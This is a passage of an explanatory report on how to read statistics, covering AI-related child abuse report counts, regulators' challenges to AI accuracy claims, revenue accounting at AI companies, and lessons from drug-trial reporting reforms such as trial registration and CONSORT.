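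The share of reports that concern AI-generated material could be 0.5 percent or 12 percent, depending on which reports are counted. The lower figure counts only the 7,000 reports of generating or possessing it. The higher figure comes from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which combines three rows into 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. Of those, 145,000 contain no text prompts, and it is often unclear what the user wanted the tool to do. The 133,000 reports with too little information could belong in any category.

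Companies also fail to label material that AI did generate. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. Counts based on the label were therefore far too high for reports about generated material and far too low for generated files.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit whose analysts assess the images themselves, publishes a figure that is easier to interpret because it has a denominator and a clear category. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images IWF recorded in 2025, or 1 percent, were AI-generated. This figure may be too low. IWF says its analysts can sometimes recognise an image as AI-generated only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened.

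Even if the share is small, AI-generated material is harming children. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with it in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. The IWF found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. The IWF's counts are much better evidence of growth than NCMEC's label, though they also depend on where analysts look.

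### OpenAI's 79-fold increase

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC also rose sharply, but for different reasons. A WIRED article from December 2025, *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, compares the first halves of 2024 and 2025:

| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 947 | 75,027 | 79 |
| Pieces of content reported | 3,252 | 74,559 | 23 |

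The average report covered 3.4 pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025. OpenAI may have begun to split its findings into more reports, so the 23-fold rise in content is probably a better measure than the rise in reports. Neither figure is a count of offenders or of different images, because OpenAI says that it may report the same user or piece of content more than once and that follow-up reports count towards the total.

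OpenAI's spokesperson gave three reasons for the increase: more users, new features that let people upload images, and greater capacity to review cases. More abuse per user is a fourth possibility. The company said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, which allows a rough calculation:

23 ÷ 4 = 5.7

The content reported per user therefore rose almost sixfold, which user growth can't explain. If OpenAI had become twice as good at finding and reporting abuse, the amount of abusive content per user would have risen about 2.9-fold. If it had become six times as good, there would have been no rise. New upload features complicate this further because they give people who already had abuse material a new place to upload it.

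OpenAI could separate some of these causes with data it presumably has. It says it reports both uploads and requests, so it could publish separate counts for each, along with the number of accounts involved and the total number of images users uploaded. A steady rate of reports per million uploads would suggest that the new features explain most of the increase. To measure the effect of better detection, OpenAI would also have to run its old and new detection methods on the same sample.

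For now, OpenAI publishes only two totals. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026, both about 69 percent more than a year earlier.

### Better reports, same label

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it had begun a several-year redesign of its reporting system that would allow more detailed reports. It added that a better form wouldn't help if companies left it blank. The meaning of the published category was still unclear in June, when Ossoff (2026), a US senator, asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to provide separate counts of reports that involved chatbots and reports that involved AI-generated material.

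Companies have changed their reporting practices faster than NCMEC has changed its reporting form. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon was having people check matches from the public web before reporting them, and it was including the files and their web addresses. More than 90 percent of xAI's reports were originally impossible for investigators to act on, but xAI had since added users' location information and, where relevant, the prompts they used to generate images.

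These improvements can themselves distort the statistics. *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, from the senator's office, cites NCMEC figures showing that investigators in the state of Georgia were sent 202 reports about AI-generated material in all of 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026. This category is narrower and more useful than "linked to AI", and abuse may well have risen. But NCMEC can't send a report to a particular state without knowing where the offence happened, so some of the increase could come from companies supplying locations they used to leave out.

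NCMEC still includes Amazon's retracted reports in its national total of 1.5 million for 2025. If Amazon now reports only what its reviewers confirm, the total for 2026 could fall by hundreds of thousands even if people are making more abuse material with AI. After a similar drop in 2024, when the number of reported incidents fell by 7 million, Souras told Congress on NCMEC's behalf that this did not mean there had been fewer crimes.

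## Accuracy claims tested by regulators

Two American authorities have examined accuracy figures that AI companies used to sell their products. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas challenged an error rate for AI-written medical summaries. Customers needed to know what counted as a severe error. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against deceptive advertising, challenged an accuracy rate for a program that detects AI-written text, and customers needed to know which kinds of text it could handle.

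### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries inside hospitals' electronic patient records. At least four large Texas hospitals used it, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised how rarely the software hallucinated, or presented something false as fact. Healthcare Dive lists a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit.

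The attorney general called the claim "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have broken the state's consumer protection law, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). However, Pieces said its agreement with the state was not a financial settlement.

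A rate this low depends on who defines "severe" and how hard they look for errors. Suppose a program writes a million summaries, and reviewers then search them for false statements. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| What counts as severe | Errors in a million summaries | Rate per 100,000 if reviewers find all of them | Rate if they find one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error harmed a patient | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
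| It could have caused serious harm if nobody had noticed | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| It concerned a drug, a dose or a diagnosis | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |

With a thorough search for errors, only the first definition gives a rate below 1 in 100,000, and it excludes errors that doctors caught in time, so the software gets credit for their vigilance. With a careless search, the rate under the second definition also falls below that limit. These errors are easy to miss because a summary with the wrong dose looks normal until someone compares it with the patient's record.

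To support a claim of less than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, even careful reviewers would have to read 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. This is because finding none in n summaries lets them be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. At five minutes per summary, the reading would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could check the summaries faster, but then the claim would depend on how many errors the software misses.

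The number of severe hallucinations also depends on the rate's unit. If the rate is per summary, the 5.4 million summaries contain fewer than 54. If it is per sentence, and each summary has 20 sentences, they contain fewer than 1,080.

Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* adds that the duty to disclose definitions covers all the company's advertising. A hospital could use a definition to see which row of the table applied, but only the auditor would test whether the count was right.

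Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one year if the company asks. Neither side had to prove its case, so hospitals still don't have an error rate that both Texas and Pieces accept.

### A detector for academic text

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, claimed that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing with over 98 percent accuracy. The claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the detector was around 53 percent accurate when tested on non-academic AI-generated text.

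Workado, whose customers were submitting marketing copy, said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned its model only for academic content. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) identifies the training material as academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

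Abstracts are short and formal, and they follow a fixed pattern. A model can learn what distinguishes a scientist's abstract from ChatGPT's version without learning anything that applies to a blog post. If its developer then tests it on more abstracts, the score will be high and will say little about other writing. A customer's result depends on the mix of texts:

overall accuracy = (academic share × accuracy on academic text) + (other share × accuracy on other text)

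The FTC's analysis gives no accuracy score for academic text. If that score were 98 percent, a customer whose texts were 10 percent academic would get an overall accuracy of (10% × 98%) + (90% × 53%), or 57.5 percent.

The FTC's 53 percent figure is also ambiguous. In its analysis, the FTC applies the figure to AI-generated text, but in its press release it applies it to "general-purpose content", which would normally include human writing. If the figure covers an even mix of human and AI texts, it is barely better than tossing a coin. If it covers only AI texts, it is the share that the detector caught, and a reader also needs to know how often the detector wrongly flagged human texts.

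In a test of 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, a detector that catches 53 of the AI texts and wrongly flags one human text is right about 152 of the 200, or 76 percent. One that flags 53 in each group is right about 100, or 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Neither is close to the 98 percent Workado claimed, but how bad the product was depends on how often it wrongly flagged human text.

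### Evidence before the claim

The FTC alleged that Workado's 98 percent claim was false or misleading, or else that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The second allegation is easier to prove because the FTC doesn't have to work out how accurate the detector is. It also means a company can't advertise a number before testing it, even if a later test confirms the number.

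The order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". For a text detector, this presumably means enough test cases of the kinds customers submit, including the output of recent AI models. Workado must keep the evidence and post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC later finalized the order, which runs for 20 years with some exceptions and includes no fine.

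A company that wants to comply has little detailed guidance. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The phrase "competent and reliable" doesn't by itself specify which baseline to use or who should rate the severity of errors.

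The evidence requirement applies most clearly to objective claims a company makes when selling to customers. It is harder to apply to a number in a research post, because the company can argue that it was reporting findings, with its methods and caveats, rather than advertising. That argument becomes much weaker if its sales staff quote the same number to a customer.

Most of the statistics that AI companies publish are only partly sales claims. OpenAI's survey of minutes saved appeared in a report for businesses, which makes it close to a sales claim, but OpenAI could defend it by producing the workers' answers. Its estimate of users in distress gives people little reason to buy ChatGPT, so advertising law doesn't fit it well. Anthropic's count of software flaws describes a security project but also promotes the models that found them. In each case, the company could have good evidence for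 its figure and still leave out the comparison that readers need.

### Gross and net revenue

The rules for reporting revenue are much more detailed than those for accuracy claims. Listed American companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and outside auditors check their annual accounts. Even so, in 2026 readers could not directly compare the revenue figures of OpenAI and Anthropic.

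The main difference concerned sales through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Semafor reported in April that when a customer spent $1 on OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted only its 20-cent share as revenue, while Anthropic counted the whole dollar on its own partner sales. Applied to the same $100 sale, with the same split, the two methods look like this:

| | Gross (Anthropic's method) | Net (OpenAI's method) |
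|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Cloud provider's share, listed as an expense | $80 | none |
| Left for the AI company | $20 | $20 |

Accountants choose between the methods based on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale or an agent. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna says this depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO different balance sheets make comparison difficult*. Both treatments comply with GAAP.

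In September, news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. In October it turned out to be $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure used Anthropic's method because investors had wanted a direct comparison. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* called the new figure "a drop from what it signaled earlier", which a reader could easily mistake for a fall in sales. If OpenAI keeps 20% of all the partner sales involved, the $20 billion gap implies about $25 billion of those sales, of which OpenAI counts only its $5 billion share.

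The choice between net and gross counting also changes the size of Anthropic's lead. Axios compared annualized figures of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, and reported that net counting would lower Anthropic's by 6 to 10 percent. That would leave a lead of $19 billion to $21 billion. Under gross counting, if partner sales were as large a part of OpenAI's business then as in September, OpenAI's figure would rise to $56 billion (40 × 70 ÷ 50) and Anthropic's lead would be $9 billion.

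| Method used for both companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $65bn | $40bn | $25bn |
| Net | $59bn to $61bn | $40bn | $19bn to $21bn |
| Gross | $65bn | $56bn | $9bn |

Anthropic was ahead on both gross revenue, which is closer to what customers spend on each company's models, and net revenue, which is closer to what each company receives.

Outsiders could work this out because accountants have names and criteria for the two methods, and converting between them requires only the value of partner sales and the company's share of them. A company that goes public also has to justify its choice of method to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which later releases the correspondence. There are no comparable recognised methods for calculating Google's percentages of AI-written code, so outsiders cannot convert one announced figure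 into the terms of another.

The accounting rules did not prevent the confusion. The $70 billion figure circulated for weeks before people with inside knowledge explained it to reporters. GAAP does not define annualized revenue. The Decoder reports that both companies multiplied four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplied monthly subscription revenue by 12.

Profit figures can differ just as much. Anthropic told investors that its operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 was 11 percent, according to a Financial Times report that Willison summarises. On the $16.8 billion of revenue it reported to them, that is a profit of about $1.8 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's amended filing for the same quarter showed an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. The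 11 percent was an adjusted margin that left out the cost of paying employees in shares, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Statistics in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential investors, includes figures about its models as well as its finances. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a statement that customers pay about 40 percent less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5.

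This statement has a baseline, but a reader also needs to know which tasks Anthropic counted for each model. For example, small tasks might cost $1 and large ones $4 on either model. If half of the older model's tasks are small, the average cost is $2.50. If customers give the newer model five small tasks for every large one, the average falls 40 percent to $1.50, even though the model hasn't improved. Anthropic may well have compared identical tasks, in which case the saving is real.

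The filing also includes a figure for the share of code written by AI. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives the figure in its headline, which says that Claude now writes 90 percent of Claude's code. As with Anthropic's earlier claims of 90 percent, the headline alone doesn't show whether the total is only merged code or also includes scripts and experiments. "Claude's code" could also be a smaller total than all the code Anthropic merges.

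In a video for investors, which Willison transcribed, Anthropic also said that Claude Mythos had got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days, whereas this used to take dozens of engineers months. It said Claude "ported or wrote almost 100%" of the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. Porting means adapting existing code, so the figure combines adaptation with new work. The three days may also cover only getting the model to run, while the months may include making it fast and reliable enough for customers.

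The SEC does not vouch for the claims in a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Auditors check the financial statements, which don't include claims about cost per task.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company over a registration statement that, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The same test applies to statistics about a model and statistics about revenue.

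However, a loosely defined statistic is harder to challenge than a revenue figure. To show that the 40 percent figure was wrong, an investor would first have to establish which tasks it covered, and might need a court order to get Anthropic's records.

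## What drug trials changed about the reporting of results and harms

Drug companies, like AI companies, test the products they sell, and for a long time they could largely decide which results to publish. Journal editors and lawmakers have since limited that freedom, often after a scandal. Researchers have measured how well these limits work, and their findings provide some evidence about what similar rules could do for AI statistics.

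### Vioxx without a placebo group

In January 1999 the drug company Merck began enrolling patients in VIGOR, a trial of its new painkiller rofecoxib, which it sold as Vioxx. The main question was whether Vioxx harmed the stomach less than an older drug, naproxen. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen*, describe how 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other, with a median follow-up of nine months. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 on naproxen. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.)

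Heart attacks followed the opposite pattern, occurring in 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Vioxx might have been causing heart attacks or naproxen might have been preventing them. The paper described the difference as a lower rate on naproxen and, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, attributed it to a protective effect on the heart. This was plausible at the time because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, and the researchers had recognised in advance that patients on such drugs might have fewer clots than patients on Vioxx. They had a reason to leave out a placebo group, since their patients were likely to need a painkiller for at least a year.

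Later comparisons with placebo distinguished between the two explanations. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the first two ratios in this table, and *Decisions by regulatory agencies* gives the third. All three ratios combine heart attacks with other events such as strokes.

| Comparison | Ratio of events |
|---|---|
| Vioxx against naproxen (VIGOR) | 2.37 |
| Vioxx against placebo (a trial called APPROVe) | 1.92 |
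| High-dose naproxen against placebo (pooled trials) | 0.92 |

For naproxen to explain the whole VIGOR result, it would have had to prevent 58 percent of these events (1 − 1 ÷ 2.37). The pooled trials suggest that it prevents about 8 percent, with a confidence interval from 33 percent fewer events to 26 percent more. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* cites observational studies that found a 14 percent reduction and later ones that found naproxen moderately raised the risk. Together, the two placebo comparisons imply a ratio of 2.09 (1.92 ÷ 0.92), close to VIGOR's 2.37. The match is rough because the trials used different doses and kinds of patients, but it points to Vioxx as the main cause.

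Merck could have learned this much sooner. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* describes a later analysis of the company's own placebo-controlled trials. Twenty-one of them had finished by December 2000, a month after the VIGOR paper appeared. In those trials, patients on Vioxx died or had a clot-related event at 2.18 times the rate of patients on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

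### Three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. Three of the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, published the figures with and without those heart attacks in *Expression of Concern* (2005).

| Heart attacks counted | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three | 17 in 2,315 patient-years | 4 in 2,316 patient-years | 4.25 |
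| With the three | 20 in 2,698 patient-years | 4 in 2,699 patient-years | 5.00 |

According to CMAJ, Merck replied that the three had occurred after a cut-off date chosen in advance. Choosing the date in advance is good practice because it stops researchers from ending the count at a convenient moment. However, the paper seems to have used a later date for stomach problems, and so counted the drug's benefit for longer than its harm. It reports 56 confirmed stomach events on Vioxx at a rate of 2.1 per 100 patient-years. This implies about 2,670 patient-years, which fits the longer period in the table and not the shorter one.

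A memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. Including them would have raised the overall ratio only modestly, but they mattered more for the paper's claim about which patients were at risk. The paper reported no significant difference in heart attacks among patients who had no established reason to take aspirin, which could reassure most people considering Vioxx. All three omitted heart attacks occurred in that group, and counting them raises its ratio from 2.25 to 3.00. The difference still falls just short of statistical significance, but Curfman and colleagues called the paper's contrast between this group and the other patients misleading.

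The paper gave heart attacks only as percentages, so readers couldn't see how few events the comparison was based on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had posted the additional heart attacks online in February 2001, almost five years before the journal published its warning. James Wright, whom five law firms in the Vioxx litigation had hired as an expert, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted then.

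### Trials missing from the journals

Researchers could also use the FDA's files to find out how many trials had never been published in a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the files on 74 company-run trials of 12 antidepressants with the published literature. Of the trials published in journals, 94 percent appeared to show that the drug worked, but the FDA judged that only 51 percent of all 74 did. Ioannidis (2008) wrote in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* that the negative trials had either gone unpublished or been "distorted" to look positive.

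A search of the journals finds only published trials, which are the wrong denominator for judging how often a drug works. The FDA has a more complete count because a company that wants approval must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of the drug. The agency also receives the plan for each trial before it starts. Its files therefore include the unpublished trials and record which outcome the company had chosen to judge each trial by. Turner's team could start with this list and look for an article matching each trial.

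Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect size in the table is the average difference between drug and placebo, divided by the typical spread of patients' scores.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
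| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Share published in agreement with the FDA's verdict | 54% | 73% |
| The same share, among trials that were not positive | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The journals thus overstated the benefit of the older drugs by about a third and of the newer ones by about a fifth. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the overstatement for the newer drugs disappeared.

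Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, shows how the wrong denominator can mislead. The FDA's files contain seven trials, two of them positive. Only those two appeared in journals, so a doctor who searched the journals would have found only positive results. For another drug, desvenlafaxine, researchers published two negative trials as a single positive article after pooling the data and changing how they handled patients who had dropped out. Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials again using the original method and found no significant benefit.

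### Registration and posted results

A public registry gives everyone a list of trials like the FDA's. The US launched its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would not publish a trial unless it was registered before enrolling patients. Registrations rose by 73 percent within five months in 2005, as the rule took effect. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a database of basic results. Registration shows that a trial exists, and posting its results makes them available even if no journal publishes them.

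Registration also makes it harder to switch outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 12 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

If researchers can choose their main outcome after the trial, they have almost an even chance of finding something to report. An AI company that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score benefits from the same kind of luck.

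Researchers can also switch the time at which they measure an outcome. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, a drug similar to Vioxx. The published article reported fewer ulcers after six months of treatment, but the researchers already had data for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage over the other drugs. If a registry entry had specified twelve months, any reader could have noticed the change.

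Neither reform removes the incentive to prefer positive results, since researchers still decide what to submit and editors still decide what to accept. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which they review a study's plan and provisionally accept the article before researchers collect data. By 2021 more than 300 journals offered the format, but few major medical journals did.

### The CONSORT checklist

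Registration doesn't help much if the final article is vague. CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996, specifies what a report of a randomised trial should contain. The 2025 version has 30 items. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues developed it by surveying more than 300 researchers, editors, patients and others, and then discussing the results with 30 experts (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025).

Several items address the faults in the Vioxx and antidepressant articles. Researchers must say where readers can find the trial's registration and original plan. They must report and explain any important change made after the trial began, including new outcomes. For each outcome, they must report how many people they analysed in each group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a heart attack, they must also give the effect in absolute and relative terms.

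CONSORT also recommends a diagram that accounts for every participant. VIGOR's would start with the 9,539 people screened, then show the 4,047 assigned to Vioxx and the 4,029 assigned to naproxen. It would then give the share who stopped taking their drug early, 29.3 percent in the Vioxx group and 28.5 percent in the naproxen group, and finally the number analyzed in each group. The similar dropout rates are reassuring. If far more people had stopped taking one drug because it made them ill, an analysis of only those who remained would have made that drug look safer than it was.

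Anthropic's dashboard of software flaws already works somewhat like this diagram, because it tracks findings from candidate to patch. A diagram of METR's trial of AI coding tools would need a box for the tasks that developers never submitted because they didn't want to do them without AI, and that box would be hard to fill in.

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting trials and doesn't set rules for designing them, so VIGOR could have satisfied every item without a placebo group. The checklist would have required a clear description of the comparison drug, but someone would still have had to notice that the drug was the wrong baseline for judging heart attack risk.

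### What counts as a serious harm

According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, the 2001 CONSORT checklist devoted a single item to harms, and evidence of poor reporting led to a separate extension in 2004. The 2025 version includes much of that extension in the main checklist. Researchers must state how they defined harms and whether they looked for them systematically, then report all harms in each group. Systematic checks matter because researchers who ask every patient about headaches will record more of them than researchers who wait for complaints.

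Trials also distinguish adverse events, which are anything medically bad that happens to a participant, from adverse reactions, which are those the treatment caused (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022, *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*). Researchers don't have to decide whether Vioxx caused a particular patient's heart attack, because they can count every heart attack in both groups and compare the rates. OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of suicidal planning is a count of something like adverse events, but it has no comparison group.

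Drug regulators distinguish serious events from severe ones. An event is serious if it causes death, threatens the patient's life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or results in lasting disability or a birth defect. "Severe" describes only how intense the event is, so a severe headache that passes by evening isn't serious, but a mild heart attack is. Readers needed the same distinction to interpret the "severe hallucination rate" that Pieces Technologies advertised.

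Many cancer trials grade the severity of adverse events on a scale from the US National Cancer Institute, so that grades from different hospitals are comparable. The scale runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death) and has criteria for each kind of event. For example, a fever of 38.5°C is grade 1, and one above 40°C that lasts no more than a day is grade 3. Software security has a similar scoring system, but Anthropic's public ledger was criticised for omitting the answers behind each score.

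### Judges who don't know the treatment

Someone still has to decide whether a case meets the written criteria, and knowing which drug the patient took may bias that decision. Many trials therefore use blinded adjudication, in which outside experts decide without knowing which drug the patient took. The VIGOR trial used it for stomach problems. If a patient reported vomiting blood and no health worker had seen it, the committee looked for a source of bleeding in the upper digestive tract and for further evidence, such as a large fall in haemoglobin.

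| Patients with stomach problems | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by trial doctors | 58 | 132 | 0.44 |
| Confirmed by the committee | 56 | 121 | 0.46 |

The VIGOR committee confirmed 93 percent of the cases, and its decisions hardly changed the ratio. Without this review, a critic could have said that the trial's doctors had exaggerated naproxen's side effects. The same experts judged cases from both drugs without knowing which drug each patient had taken, so if they were too strict or too lenient, the error would have affected both groups. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirm about the same share of the software flaws Claude reports, but they judge findings only from Anthropic's models.

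VIGOR had independent, blinded committees review heart problems too. They could confirm that heart attacks had occurred, but without a placebo group they could not tell whether naproxen had prevented others.

Many trials still report harms badly. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials against the 2022 version of the harms checklist and found that the typical trial met only half the items. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 nose surgery trials had fully defined their outcomes, including harms, and explained how and when they measured them. These are two small fields, and many of the trials are older than the checklist.

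### Did registration change the results?

The most striking evidence that registration works comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
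| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

One possible explanation is that researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, and registration stopped them. Kaplan and Irvin found some direct support for this. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been able to make that the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) would have counted as positive, depending on whether the twelve included the two trials that actually succeeded. That is almost the same share as before 2000.

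But Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. None of the early trials registered in advance and all of the later ones did, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The funding institute was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin considered whether good new drugs had become scarce, but thought it unlikely because nearly all the treatments had been studied before.

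Trials also changed what they measured, but this doesn't explain the fall in the share that showed a benefit. About half of the early trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without saving lives, while most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Among the trials in the paper's lists whose main outcome was deaths or events of this kind, 7 of 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

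The 8 percent may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, or 28 percent, favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably reduced the share of positive heart trials, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The twelve trials with a benefit on some other outcome are better evidence than the fall from 57 to 8 percent, because they show what researchers could have reported under the old rules.

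### Outcomes that still change

Registration works only if someone compares the article with the registered plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers.

In 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent), the article had left out a planned outcome, changed its status or added a new one without saying so. Trials had an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The 87 percent includes both trivial and important changes, and the researchers didn't judge whether a change made the treatment look better. A less common but more worrying problem was that 13 trials (19 percent) left out at least one of their main outcomes entirely.

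COMPare's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, after a median delay of 99 days, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Some editors said there wasn't enough space to report every planned outcome, although the same articles included new ones. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that a plan can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair point, but CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome as long as they declare it. COMPare's team added two measures after its own study began, and disclosed this.

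The *New England Journal of Medicine* also argued that readers could compare the article with the plan themselves, but COMPare's experts needed one to seven hours per trial to do this. An AI company that publishes enough raw material for a patient outsider to find a mistake does better than one that publishes nothing, but few readers will have the time to look.

Legal requirements to register trials and report their results have been easy to ignore. Turner and colleagues write that more than $5 billion in fines had accrued under the 2007 law but remained uncollected, which they attribute to a lack of political will. They also cite a study of depression trials, which found that proper registration and reporting had improved but were still rare years after both became mandatory. Many journals that officially require registration still publish trials that were registered late or never.

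The CONSORT checklist has a somewhat better record. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. Those journals may attract more careful researchers, so the review doesn't prove that the checklist improved reporting. Turner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity could have improved the reporting of antidepressant trials without any new rules.

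### Where AI is different

AI companies could most easily copy the medical reforms that take little time. A company could publish its definition, denominator and baseline before it collects the data for its next statistic. It could ask reviewers to grade findings without telling them which model produced each one. Some medical checklists already have versions for trials of AI.

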